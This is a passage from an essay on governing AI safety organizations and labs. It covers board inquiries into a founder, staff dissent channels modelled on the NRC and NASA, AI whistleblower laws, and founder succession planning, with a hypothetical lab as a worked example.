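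Directors can reduce this risk by first requesting records as part of an ordinary review of recent releases. A bylaw could also freeze the board's membership for up to 60 days while independent directors investigate a chief executive. Without the time limit, directors could open an inquiry just to protect their own seats.

The board should hire a lawyer who does not work for the founder. The organization's own general counsel usually reports to the chief executive and may turn out to be a witness, as Kwon was at OpenAI. Hiring advisers is not enough, since OpenAI's old board had advisers, whom WilmerHale later interviewed. Directors should also ask their lawyer to argue the founder's side and list what the board has not yet proved.

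Once the board has checked the facts, it should consider measures short of leave or dismissal and record why each would or would not work. If none would, it needs an interim leader who knows the reasons for the decision, is willing to explain them to staff, and has agreed to serve whether or not colleagues approve. The board should also have a second candidate ready and make sure that the interim leader can sign contracts, pay salaries and halt a release as soon as they take over.

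The directors should then write down what they will tell employees and funders, including at least one example they can prove. OpenAI's directors had such an example in the safety approvals that, according to Hagey, Altman had misreported. A lawyer may object to naming incidents in public, but directors can often tell staff or a major funder more in private. A director should contact large funders shortly before the announcement, and the board should already know how long the organization could operate if its largest funder withdrew.

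The board should vote only then, and each director should say beforehand what new fact would change their mind. A petition shows how much support the founder has, which the board should already have estimated, but it does not show that the accusations are false.

Suppose an engineer at Tarn Research tells a director that Karin Holt misled the board about the testing tool. Holt had said that an outside expert reviewed its security before release, but the engineer believes that no review took place. The other four directors could proceed like this:

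| Day | What Tarn's directors do |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Ask for the review papers for all recent releases |
| 3 | Find none for the tool, hire their own lawyer and call the expert, who says that Tarn never contacted her |
| 4 | Vote to withdraw the tool until somebody has reviewed it |
| 5 | Give Holt the accusation in writing and ask for her answer |
| 8 | Find her answer unconvincing, and confirm that the research director will act in her place |
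| 9 | Call the two main foundations, put Holt on paid leave for 30 days and explain the reason to staff |
| 39 | Read the lawyer's written findings and decide whether Holt returns, returns with fewer powers or leaves |

The public is safer from the fourth day, before anyone has judged Holt's honesty. If she had only confused two tools, the directors could stop on the fifth day, and she would have lost only some time. The call to the foundations is the board's riskiest step, because they provide most of Tarn's budget. If both say they will stop funding Tarn without Holt, the directors can still offer to let her return after the inquiry if someone else approves releases. They would have much less to offer if they had already dismissed her.

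## Letting staff object to a founder's safety decisions

Tarn's directors could investigate Karin Holt only because an engineer told one of them about the testing tool. That engineer had to choose a director, guess how the director would react and hope that Holt didn't find out. A dissent channel makes this easier by giving staff a set way to object to a decision and get an answer from someone other than the person who made it.

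### Why staff stay silent

Most people at an AI safety organization joined because they believe in its mission, and many think the founder understands it better than they do. A researcher who doubts that a release is safe may assume the founder knows something she doesn't. If the founder often speaks publicly about catastrophe, she may also think he doesn't need to be warned about it.

Concerns about money and careers can also discourage staff from objecting. An employee with $2 million in unsold shares could lose a lot if a launch fails, and more if she is dismissed before the rest of her shares vest. Few organizations do similar work, and they hire on each other's recommendations. Objecting can also look disloyal when rivals and critics would welcome news of a dispute.

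People keep quiet even when they have no shares to lose. *Stifling Dissent*, the Project On Government Oversight's review of dissent channels at six federal agencies, found that some employees saw the channels as traps for identifying the disloyal. It also cites a 2009 review of the New York Federal Reserve Bank, whose staff had noticed problems before the financial crisis but were afraid to contradict their superiors. In a 2013 survey, only a third of Federal Reserve employees thought it was safe to speak up and challenge things constructively.

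For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees from various industries, 34 of whom had at some point kept an important concern from their boss, most often because they feared that others would think badly of them. Psychological safety is the shared belief that a team won't punish its members for asking questions, admitting mistakes or disagreeing. For *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Edmondson studied 51 teams at a manufacturer and found that teams with more psychological safety were more likely to discuss errors and ask for feedback. The cause could partly run the other way, since handling errors well gives a team's members reason to feel safe.

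### Whether internal reports catch problems

The largest study of internal reporting covers ordinary misconduct. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analyzed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies at about the top sixth in use of their reporting systems had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 percent lower settlements over three years than companies with average use. In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, they conclude that a large number of reports does not necessarily mean that a company has more problems.

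The link between internal reports and fewer lawsuits is a correlation, and well-run companies may both attract reports and avoid lawsuits. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* attributes the data to NAVEX Global, a company that sells reporting systems. The reports also concern things like theft and harassment, where an investigator can often establish what happened, whereas deciding whether a model is safe enough to release takes judgment.

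Stubben and Welch found, however, that fast-growing companies and those with weaker governance used their internal reporting systems less, according to Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines a Clear Return on Investment*. A lab that doubles its staff every year and gets no reports therefore can't assume that its staff have no concerns.

A reporting system may even do harm if the organization doesn't act on the reports. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire*, a 2023 laboratory experiment, tested systems in which the organization punished misconduct only mildly. The paper describes such mild punishment as the usual case.

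### Why a devil's advocate is a poor substitute

A founder who wants to hear objections may ask a loyal deputy to argue the other side. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this works as well as real disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant discussed how much compensation to award in a case and learned that two others also preferred a low sum. In some groups, a third person wanted a high sum, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked that person to play devil's advocate. The preprogrammed arguments were the same either way.

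When participants wrote down their thoughts about the case after the discussion, those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly came up with more reasons for their original view, while those who had faced sincere dissent considered other possibilities. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate, whose real opinion either matched the assigned role, contradicted it or was unknown. Groups with the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the devil's advocates.

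The participants had no boss present, so the experiments are weak evidence about whether a real dissenter would dare to speak. A devil's advocate may also be better than no dissenter. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, found that groups made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation alone. But if Holt wants to test her plan to release a tool, she will probably learn more from an engineer who thinks the release is a mistake than from a deputy who has agreed to play devil's advocate.

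Her colleagues may also speak more freely once one person has objected. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged the length of lines after everyone else in the group had given the same wrong answer. When one other person answered correctly, they made about three-quarters fewer errors. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist that a challenge to the majority "actually liberates people", even when the challenger is wrong.

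### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's model

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates reactors, created its formal dissent process in 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident. Staff can now file a "non-concurrence" against a draft or a "differing professional opinion" against a settled position. The agency's directive, NRC (2023), sets out how the second works:

1. The objector, usually after discussing the matter with managers, describes the position she disputes, its importance for safety and what could happen if it stands. A manager can submit the objection for her to keep her name confidential.
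2. A panel of normally three people reviews it. One comes from a list she supplies, and none should have authority over her.
3. She and the panel agree on a summary of the issues, and the panel writes a report.
4. A senior manager, usually the head of the office whose position is in dispute, decides and explains the decision in writing. The panel's advice is not binding.
5. An employee can appeal to the agency's executive director or, for some offices, to the commissioners. A contractor cannot appeal.

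The objector must carry out the final decision even if she still disagrees with it.

The process can change decisions. POGO describes a 2019 case in which an employee disputed the agency's handling of reactor fuel. The agency rejected his objection, but after he appealed, it clarified its policies and thanked him.

The main weakness of the NRC's process for staff objections has been slowness. The 2023 directive aimed for a decision within 135 business days, or about six months, and most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days. In March 2026, the agency cut the target to between 11 and 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff now rank each objection by its importance for safety, and reviewers work on nothing else until they finish. Two trials of the faster process for drafts took an average of 7.5 business days.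 A lab needs an answer about that quickly, but two trials are not much evidence that faster reviews are as good. Whoever ranks the objections can also sideline an important one by calling it minor.

Many staff who object say they suffered for it. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reports a survey in which three-quarters said they had received poor performance reviews after dissenting. About 63 percent felt excluded from work activities, and only 32 percent thought the agency had fully considered their views. In a 2016 survey cited by POGO, every respondent who had filed a differing professional opinion reported some negative consequence.

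These surveys covered few people, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The agency's inspector general did confirm several of the complaints about reviews. An internal study released in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) found no conclusive evidence that reprisals were pervasive. It argued that perceived reprisals matter as much as real ones, because employees who believe a colleague was punished may keep quiet.

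### NASA's model

NASA gives staff who object to a program's safety decisions a senior ally outside the program. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators called for a technical authority independent of the shuttle program. NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health. According to NASA (2023), the agency appoints and funds them separately from the programs they oversee, so a program manager who wants to launch on time cannot cut their budgets.

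The technical authorities also guide formal dissents through review. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement important enough for higher managers to review promptly. A dissent can go as high as the NASA Administrator.

NASA had independent technical authorities with separate funding throughout Boeing's Starliner program, but this did not by itself prevent bad decisions. In 2024, the spacecraft carried two astronauts to the International Space Station but had such serious problems that they returned on another spacecraft. NASA published its investigation in February 2026. According to Scientific American, Administrator Jared Isaacman said the most troubling failure was "decision-making and leadership", not the hardware. KQ2 reports that the investigation also found critical weaknesses in NASA's oversight model.

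A founder-led lab can borrow from both agencies, but it has to change who decides:

| | NRC | NASA | Founder-led lab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who helps the objector | A program manager and a review panel | A technical authority with separate funding | A safety lead who answers to the board |
| Who decides first | Usually the head of the office concerned | A higher-level manager | An outside director, if the founder made the decision |
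| Final appeal | The executive director or the commissioners | The Administrator | The board's safety committee |

At both the NRC and NASA, the agency's leaders make the final decision on a staff objection. The president appoints the NRC's commissioners and NASA's Administrator, and Congress questions them, so they have some reason to be careful. The NRC's executive director is a career official but reports to the commissioners. If a lab used the same process, the founder would make the final decision.

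### Designing the channel

Tarn can start by letting any current or recent employee or contractor object to any safety decision, including a decision to skip a test or to use a dangerous model internally. They should not have to allege that anyone broke a rule. The author who objected when Holt softened a report had no misconduct to allege and simply disagreed about what readers needed to know.

The objection should go to a named outside director, with a second director as backup in case the first has a conflict of interest. Holt should still explain her reasons, because she may be right and may know something the objector doesn't. The director can ask for those reasons without naming the objector, but this gives the objector little protection when only a few people know the facts. Four engineers understood the testing tool, and Holt could easily guess which of them had complained. The director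 could hide the source better by asking the same safety questions about every recent release.

The director should answer an objection in writing within ten working days, saying which parts they accept, which they reject and why, and what new evidence would change the decision. If the objector is not satisfied, the whole board should hear an appeal.

Tarn must also decide whether to delay a disputed decision during the review. An automatic delay would let any of the 30 staff hold up a decision. If each of them independently objected to 5 percent of releases, about 79 percent of releases would draw at least one objection. Instead, the director could be allowed to delay a decision for up to ten working days if it would be hard to undo and the objector has raised evidence that nobody has answered. Publishing an attack tool would qualify, while postponing a routine test probably would not. If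 someone objects to a pause, the pause should continue during the review.

Protection from retaliation has to cover exclusion from projects as well as dismissal, since exclusion is common and hard to prove. For a year after an objection, Tarn could require the director's consent before anyone dismisses or demotes the objector, cuts her pay or takes her off a project. Someone outside her chain of command could also compare her reviews and assignments with those of similar colleagues. Putting these protections in employment contracts would make them harder for a founder to withdraw.

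Every quarter, the board should receive a list of all objections, including how long each took to answer and what changed as a result. The list should include withdrawn objections, because the founder may have pressed someone to withdraw one.

In *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, a review for the NRC, Harrison (2018) points out that a sound objection improves a decision only if someone raises it and the process then reaches the right answer. If staff raise 30 percent of their sound objections and reviewers judge 80 percent of those correctly, the organization will act on 24 percent of all sound objections. Perfect reviewers would increase this to only 30 percent, but if staff became willing to raise 60 percent of their sound objections, it would rise to 48 percent with the same reviewers. An organization in this position should protect its objectors before it looks for better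 reviewers.

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission formally dispute about ten or fewer of the thousands of decisions it makes each year. That should reassure founders who fear that a formal channel for objections would bring more complaints than they can handle, though the number may be low partly because staff fear retaliation.

### What the labs offer

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back vested equity, and it released former employees from the agreements. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked labs to drop such agreements and to create an anonymous route to the board, regulators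 and an independent expert body. They also asked labs not to retaliate against staff who went public after other routes had failed.

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in October 2024, gives staff an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation for good-faith reports. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as revised the same month, promised an anonymous way to report suspected breaches of it to the responsible scaling officer, and a route to the board if the report concerned that officer. It also ruled out non-disparagement terms that could stop people from raising safety concerns. Google's code of conduct, which covers Google DeepMind, forbids retaliation against people who report possible violations of the code.

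These policies are most useful when someone may have broken a rule, and less useful to a researcher who thinks a release would be a mistake even though it follows every rule. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer is a co-founder, so a report under that procedure would go to a founder first, even if it concerned a decision the founders had made together.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and some people thought the companies should stop training new ones. Researchers and employees told Mills they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety. Several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

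OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own detriment, and that keeping a model internal did not make it safe. If Anthropic is right about internal models, a dissent channel that covers only public releases would miss some of the most important decisions.

Mills doesn't say what share of employees hold these views, and her sources may be unusually worried. Her sources also describe a debate inside the companies, so some staff already raise concerns, but debate alone doesn't oblige anyone to answer them. With a channel like Tarn's, a researcher could file an objection to one model and know by a set date who had considered it and why they had agreed or disagreed. People who get such answers may still talk to journalists, but they would have less reason to.

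### What the law protects

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | Main gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Most other staff, smaller harms and reports to the press |
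| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security vulnerabilities, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | It protects nobody unless it becomes law, and would leave out lesser or uncertain dangers |
| EU whistleblower directive, extended to the AI Act in August 2026 | People who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of the AI Act | Unwise decisions that comply with the act |

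SB 53 comes closest to requiring a dissent channel. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and tell officers and directors about reports at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone accused in the report. But the law does not require the company to give a reasoned answer, and the disputed decision can go ahead in the meantime.

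SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers even when no law has been broken, so it covers some decisions that are lawful but unwise. But the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines, roughly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A researcher who sees an ambiguous test result may not know whether the danger is specific and substantial enough for the law to protect her. SB 53 would not protect Tarn's engineers, because Tarn does not train frontier models.

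The EU's AI Office has accepted anonymous reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act through a secure online tool since November 2025. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a founder who ignores such a risk may well be breaking it. However, the Act still permits some poor choices made after a proper assessment.

Government employees have a similar gap in protection. POGO found that federal whistleblower laws often do not protect people who merely disagree with a policy, and that nobody had tested whether the laws protect someone who uses a dissent channel. A law against poor judgment is hard to write, and courts would struggle to decide which objections deserved protection. An organization can provide much of the missing protection itself by promising in its contracts to protect anyone who objects to a safety decision in good faith,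 even if they turn out to be wrong.

### Signs that a channel works

Staff have to be willing to use the channel, but the number of objections is hard to interpret because, as Harrison notes, it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. A former deputy administrator of the US Agency for International Development recalled only one use of the channel it created in 2011, but he told POGO that more staff began bringing problems directly to his office once the channel existed. Directors can ask staff in an anonymous survey whether they kept a safety concern to themselves in the past year. If a fifth of them did and nobody used the channel, people probably don't trust it.

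Staff should also get answers on time, especially when the objection is inconvenient. The board can check whether objections to the founder's own decisions took longer to answer than others. It should also count how many decisions took effect before the objector got an answer, because an answer after a release may be too late to matter.

Finally, some objections should change decisions. If a founder is right nine times in ten when staff object, ten objections in a row would lead to no change about 35 percent of the time, which is no cause for alarm. Thirty in a row would lead to no change only about 4 percent of the time, so at that point the directors should suspect that nobody is seriously considering the objections. They could ask an outside expert to review five of the rejected objections, and ask the staff who filed them whether they would object again.

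## Planning for the founder's departure

A dissent channel or an informed board helps while the founder is in charge, but the organization also needs to prepare separately for the founder's death, retirement or removal. After a sudden death, someone must be able to act the same day. A planned handover gives the founder time to pass on knowledge, but it also lets the founder keep interfering. After a forced exit, the successor may have little time and may face a hostile predecessor.

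### When a founder dies

*Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (Becker and Hvide, 2022) used the deaths of nearly 1,500 Norwegian entrepreneurs to measure how much their companies depended on them. Deaths are useful for this because, unlike resignations, they usually have little to do with how the company is doing. Small startups that lost an entrepreneur were more likely to close. Larger ones mostly stopped growing, and their sales were about 60 percent lower on average than those of similar startups that had not lost one.

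*Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2015), an earlier version of the study, compared 205 companies whose majority owner had died with companies that started in the same year and had similar founders who survived. The deaths lowered a company's chance of still being active by about 16 percentage points. Becker and Hvide expected a dip and then a recovery, but found no recovery within five years. A chief executive's death also did much more damage if that person had founded the company, so the disruption of changing leaders was probably not the only cause.

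These companies were tiny, with a median of three employees in their first year. In the 2015 version, the effect disappeared in the largest fifth, which had more than eight employees. Becker and Hvide also cite a study of 53 listed American companies, in which share prices tended to fall when a chief executive died but rise if the executive was also the founder. Investors may have thought those founders had stayed too long. The evidence therefore applies better to a nonprofit with ten staff than to a lab with thousands.

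*The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that more employees leave after a founder's departure, especially at older and larger startups and among people who had worked with the founder longest. Within the same year, a lab could lose both its founder and the colleagues best able to explain the founder's safety decisions. NBER's *Assessing the Importance of Key Personnel at Startup Firms* describes lasting damage at American startups after the death of a founder or an important early employee, so a succession plan should also cover a few senior staff.

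The closest evidence on organizations with a cause comes from a study of 2,593 American magazines founded between 1741 and 1860, many of which promoted a religion or a social reform. Haveman and Khaire (2004), in *Survival beyond succession?*, found that magazines whose founding editor had left failed at a rate about 74 percent higher than otherwise similar ones. The departure of a founding publisher, who handled the money and the printing, made no clear difference. An AI safety nonprofit may likewise find it easier to replace a founder who runs the finances than one who decides what is worth studying.

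Haveman and Khaire conclude that losing the editor harmed strongly ideological magazines most, because equally committed successors were hard to find. However, their results list strong ideology as 1 and weak ideology as 3, which would reverse the finding. The labels are probably a mistake, but the study is still shaky evidence for a plausible idea. Some editors may also have left because their magazines were already failing.

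### An emergency plan for a lab

An emergency succession plan specifies who takes over each of the leader's powers if the leader is suddenly gone. The person best able to run a lab may be the wrong person to decide whether a model is safe, so the plan should name a deputy for each kind of safety decision as well as an acting chief executive.

| Decision | Who takes it over | What that person needs beforehand | Limit during the interim |
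| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halt a training run or withdraw a model | Head of security, or either of two named engineers | Working credentials for the computers and the public service | None |
| Release a model | Safety lead and acting chief executive together | The original test results and written authority to approve | Existing safety rules apply in full |
| Relax a safety rule | Nobody | Nothing | Waits for a permanent leader |
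| Withhold a finding | Head of research and an outside director together | Contacts at regulators and other labs | The board reviews it within 30 days |
| Sign contracts and pay staff | Finance chief | Signing rights that banks and suppliers have already accepted | No new contract may restrict safety testing |

Deputies need their own credentials, because a copy of the founder's password is useless if the system also sends a code to the founder's locked phone. Each deputy also needs a backup. If the deputy and the backup are each reachable 90 percent of the time, independently of each other, both will be unreachable only 1 percent of the time. The organization loses most of that protection when they take the same flight.

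The plan should take effect under set conditions, for example once the founder has been unreachable for 24 hours, or for one hour if a model is causing harm. The board chair can announce that the plan is in effect, or an outside director can if the founder is the chair. The acting chief executive's term should end after 90 days unless the board renews it, because a long interim leaves difficult questions unanswered.

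The ban on loosening safety rules matters most when an acting leader wants the permanent job. Investors may be nervous after the founder's death, and a quick release would reassure them. If the acting leader has no power to relax a rule, nobody gains much by pressing them to do it. The ban should also cover changes the founder had approved but not yet carried out, since the founder can no longer reconsider them after new test results.

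A complete ban on loosening rules during the transition could occasionally be dangerous. For instance, a confidentiality rule might stop engineers from warning another lab about an attack on its systems. The plan could allow an exception if the safety lead and a majority of the outside directors agree in writing, with the exception expiring when a permanent leader arrives. The safety lead should be able to tighten a rule alone.

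The plan should also cover the founder's votes. In the Norwegian companies that Becker and Hvide studied, four years after the founder's death, the founder's family still owned more than half the shares on average. If a lab's founder holds a majority of the votes, heirs who have never thought about AI safety could choose its directors. The charter can prevent this by turning the founder's special shares into ordinary ones at death, or by passing the votes attached to them to a trust. At Anthropic, no founder can leave control to an heir this way, because the seven founders share one block of votes, which lapses once too few of them remain.

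Finally, the lab should rehearse the plan every year. The board can pick a day without telling the deputies, ask the founder to stay offline, and have the deputies halt a test run, withdraw a dummy model and make a payment. Someone should also give them a plausible reason to relax a safety rule, to see whether they refuse. Rehearsals also help catch lapsed credentials, which tend to go unnoticed. If eight passwords, certificates and signing rights each have a 5 percent chance of lapsing during a year, the chance that at least one lapses is about 34 percent.

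### When the board removes the founder

Forced exits are common enough that every board should plan for one. In *The Founder's Dilemmas*, a talk at Stanford, Wasserman (2012) reported that half the founders in his data on startups had been replaced as chief executive a little more than four years after founding their companies. Boards had initiated 73 percent of those changes, so they had removed about 37 percent of all the founders from the role by then.

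A startup's success often leads to its founder being replaced sooner. Wasserman found that the risk of replacement rises when a startup finishes developing its product and each time it raises money, partly because the company starts to need different skills. Founders who have just succeeded are also the least willing to hear that they should leave. A lab's board should therefore review its succession plan after a successful launch or a large investment, even though the review may seem least necessary then.

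Companies that replace a founder do worse on average, but this may be because boards replace founders when a company is already in trouble. In *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, Chen (2021) analyzes 4,172 Danish startups and argues that replacement is most likely at the worst and the best performers. Startups that replaced their founder were much more likely to fail, but those that survived grew considerably faster.

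In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (2017), Ewens and Marx studied 11,929 venture-backed startups, about 15 percent of which had replaced at least one founder. To separate the effect of replacement from how well a startup was already doing, they used changes in how strictly 14 American states enforced noncompete agreements, which stop executives from moving to a competitor. Stricter enforcement makes it harder to hire a replacement, regardless of how well the startup is doing. They estimated that replacing a founder made a stock market listing or an attractive sale more likely. Replacement seemed to help more when the founder then left the company altogether.

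The finding about founders who leave is more relevant to a lab, because a profitable listing is not evidence of safety. A founder whom the board has removed still has friends on the staff and may want the successor to fail, so the board should normally insist that the founder leave entirely. The board also needs a successor who has already agreed to serve, which OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023.

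### A clean break or a continuing role

*Making Founder Successions Work* (Tuomala, Yeh and Milway, 2018), the best-known study of planned handovers, found that organizations did best on all three of its measures when the founder stayed and the successor came from inside. For the study, the Bridgespan Group, a consultancy for nonprofits, randomly sampled 2,000 American nonprofits from a list of larger ones and found 106 whose founders had stepped down between 2009 and 2015. A survey supplied another 202 cases. Of the founders in the survey, 45 percent kept some role, 31 percent left on good terms and 24 percent left involuntarily.

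| Outcome | Founder stays, inside successor | All other founder transitions | Rate among forced exits that would explain the whole gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue grew faster than at a control group | 47% | 39% | 22% |
| Successor stayed more than three years | 73% | 65% | 48% |
| Organization called the transition a success | 88% | 69% | 29% |

Selection could explain these results, because the "other transitions" include forced exits, which Tuomala and colleagues call the least likely to succeed. If a quarter of all transitions combined a continuing founder with an inside successor, forced exits made up about 32 percent of the rest. The last column shows how low the success rates of forced exits would then have to be to account for the whole advantage, assuming every friendly transition did equally well. Those rates are low, but they are believable for organizations in a crisis.

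The differences in revenue and in successors' tenure are also too small to mean much in a sample of 106. Even if the two groups were the same size, chance would produce a gap of 8 percentage points or more about 40% of the time. Chance probably doesn't explain the larger gap in reported success, but people who arranged a continuing role have some reason to say it worked. Boards also tend to keep founders who already get on with their successors.

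Bridgespan's results show that a founder can stay without ruining the handover, but not that staying improves it. In the Japanese survey of nonprofits, however, organizations did worse the more influence their founders kept. Both results could be true if founders do little harm in an agreed, limited role but a lot when they keep influence over everything.

In the Bridgespan survey, 74 percent of respondents saw a positive effect when a founder who had stepped down helped set strategy from the board, compared with only 36 percent when the founder did so as a member of staff. But a founder on the board helps decide whether the successor keeps the job. Wendy Kopp, the founder of Teach For America, chaired its board after stepping down and later called this a mistake. She was in effect her successors' boss, which made it harder to mentor them.

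For an AI safety organization, giving the departing founder a paid advisory role that ends on a fixed date is usually better than a clean break. Advisers scored reasonably well in the survey, at 75 percent for mentoring the successor and 96 percent for fundraising. A clean break is better if the founder's safety judgment prompted the change, or if staff would keep asking the founder to overrule the new leader.

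### A handover month by month

Month 0 is when the successor takes over.

| Month | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| −12 | The founder and the board agree on a date and write down which powers will move |
| −9 | The founder records the reason for each safety rule, including options the organization rejected |
| −6 | The board chooses the successor, who from now on gives a written answer to each safety question before hearing the founder's |
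| −3 | The successor takes over meetings with regulators, labs and donors |
| 0 | The title, signing rights, credentials and any special votes pass to their new holders on the same day |
| 1 to 3 | The founder stays away from the office and answers only factual questions |
| 4 | The founder may return as an adviser on one or two named projects |
| 6 | The board repeats the audit of the last ten safety decisions |
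| 12 | The advisory role ends unless the successor asks the board to renew it |

The six months before the handover are the best chance to compare the founder's judgment with the successor's. If they disagree on three questions out of ten, directors should check whether the successor was more or less cautious and ask both for their evidence. Until the handover, the organization can follow the more cautious answer. Afterwards, the successor's view should count under the normal decision rules, or staff will keep asking the founder to overrule the successor.

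After month 0, the founder should no longer approve releases, change safety rules, hire or dismiss safety staff, choose directors or speak to regulators for the organization. The founder also shouldn't keep a personal veto over releases, because a former leader who can halt anything still has a great deal of power over the new one. This holds even though wrongly halting work is usually safer than wrongly continuing it. A founder who thinks a release is dangerous can use the dissent channel and get a written answer from an outside director.

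Right To Play, an international children's charity, shows how much detail such an agreement needs. Its founder, Johann Koss, and his successor, Kevin Frey, signed a document that gave Frey authority over staff and left Koss responsible for relationships with funders. Disputes would go to the board chair, then to a committee and finally to the full board, though none ever got that far. Even so, after a move put the two men's offices side by side, staff found it hard to tell who was in charge, and Koss gave up his office.

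### Three AI organizations

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) lost its first chief executive, Daniel Gross, on June 29, 2025, a year after he founded it with Ilya Sutskever and Daniel Levy. The founders had described safe superintelligence as "our mission, our name, and our entire product road map" (Fortune, 2024). Gross joined Meta, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says, "We have the compute, we have the team"*.

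The change seems to have been partly planned. In a message to staff and investors four days later, published by SSI (2025), Sutskever wrote that Gross's time there "has been winding down." Sutskever became chief executive and Levy president, and the technical team continued to report to Sutskever. SSI lost a co-founder who had also helped finance it through a fund he ran with Nat Friedman. But it stayed independent and could still attract money. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reported that Nvidia took a substantial stake in SSI a year later, when it had no product.

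SSI survived the departure of one founder, Gross, by relying more on another, Sutskever. Sutskever now runs both the company and its research, so losing him would probably do much more damage. SSI has not published a plan for his departure. Any investor or director could reasonably ask who would take over his safety decisions, and whether that person already makes any of them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, has changed leaders several times without losing him. Luke Muehlhauser handed over to Nate Soares in 2015, and Soares handed over to Malo Bourgon in 2023. Both successors already worked at MIRI. Soares stayed as president and Yudkowsky became chair of the board, much as Bridgespan would recommend.

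These handovers kept MIRI running, but they are little evidence of how much it depended on Yudkowsky. In early 2024, the institute announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of the technical research it was known for. It gave up much of that research because its leaders, including Yudkowsky and Soares, doubted it could succeed in time. They may have been right. But Yudkowsky's ideas had guided MIRI under every recent leader, and an outsider who looked only at who held the title of chief executive would have missed his influence.

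The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005 and directed it until it closed on April 16, 2024. According to the institute, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The closure broke up a group that had helped establish research on existential risk. One part of the institute's work survived because the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began there, had become a separate organization in 2021.

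Bostrom stayed until the institute closed, so his departure did not cause the closure. A founder's relationship with a host can contribute to such a dispute, and a different director might have got on better with the faculty, but the public record doesn't show whether this would have happened. A successor would still have faced the same freeze. An institute inside a university needs a plan for losing its host as well as its founder. For example, it could set up a separate legal body able to employ its staff and receive grants.

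### A successor who drops the mission

Even after a smooth handover, a successor can abandon the organization's purpose without announcing it. The new leader might move computing power from safety tests to products, take a long time to fill a vacant safety post, and rewrite a strict rule as a guideline. Each step may have a sensible explanation. But a leader who loosens one of twelve safety rules every three months will have loosened eight after two years, even though no board meeting considered more than one.

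Directors should compare the organization's current rules with those in force on the day of the handover, as well as with the previous quarter's. For the first two years, loosening any rule could require the consent of the mission guardians, who would publish their reasons. The guardians also need the power to start the successor's removal, because the successor could otherwise wait two years and then loosen all the rules at once.

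A board can detect some of this danger before it appoints a successor. It could give each candidate the evidence from five difficult past decisions, including one that the founder got wrong, and ask what the organization should have done. A candidate who agrees with the founder every time may only be telling the board what it wants to hear. The board should also avoid tying most of the successor's pay to revenue or a stock market listing, since that can reward the successor for dropping a safety rule.

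Changing an organization too fast can itself be dangerous. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006), a study of young technology companies in Silicon Valley, argues that changing the founder's approach to employing people destabilizes a company more than replacing the founder with an outsider. A successor might do well to leave hiring, pay and the structure of the safety team unchanged for the first year. This would also help keep long-serving staff, who are the most likely to leave after a founder does.

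These safeguards shouldn't oblige a successor to preserve everything the founder did, since the founder may have been wrong. MIRI gave up much of its research program while keeping the aim of preventing an AI catastrophe. A new leader should be free to replace methods that don't work, as long as someone else has to agree before the organization accepts more risk. Directors can use the founder's written reasons to distinguish a rule that no longer serves its purpose from one that has only become burdensome.

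## Safeguards for small safety nonprofits

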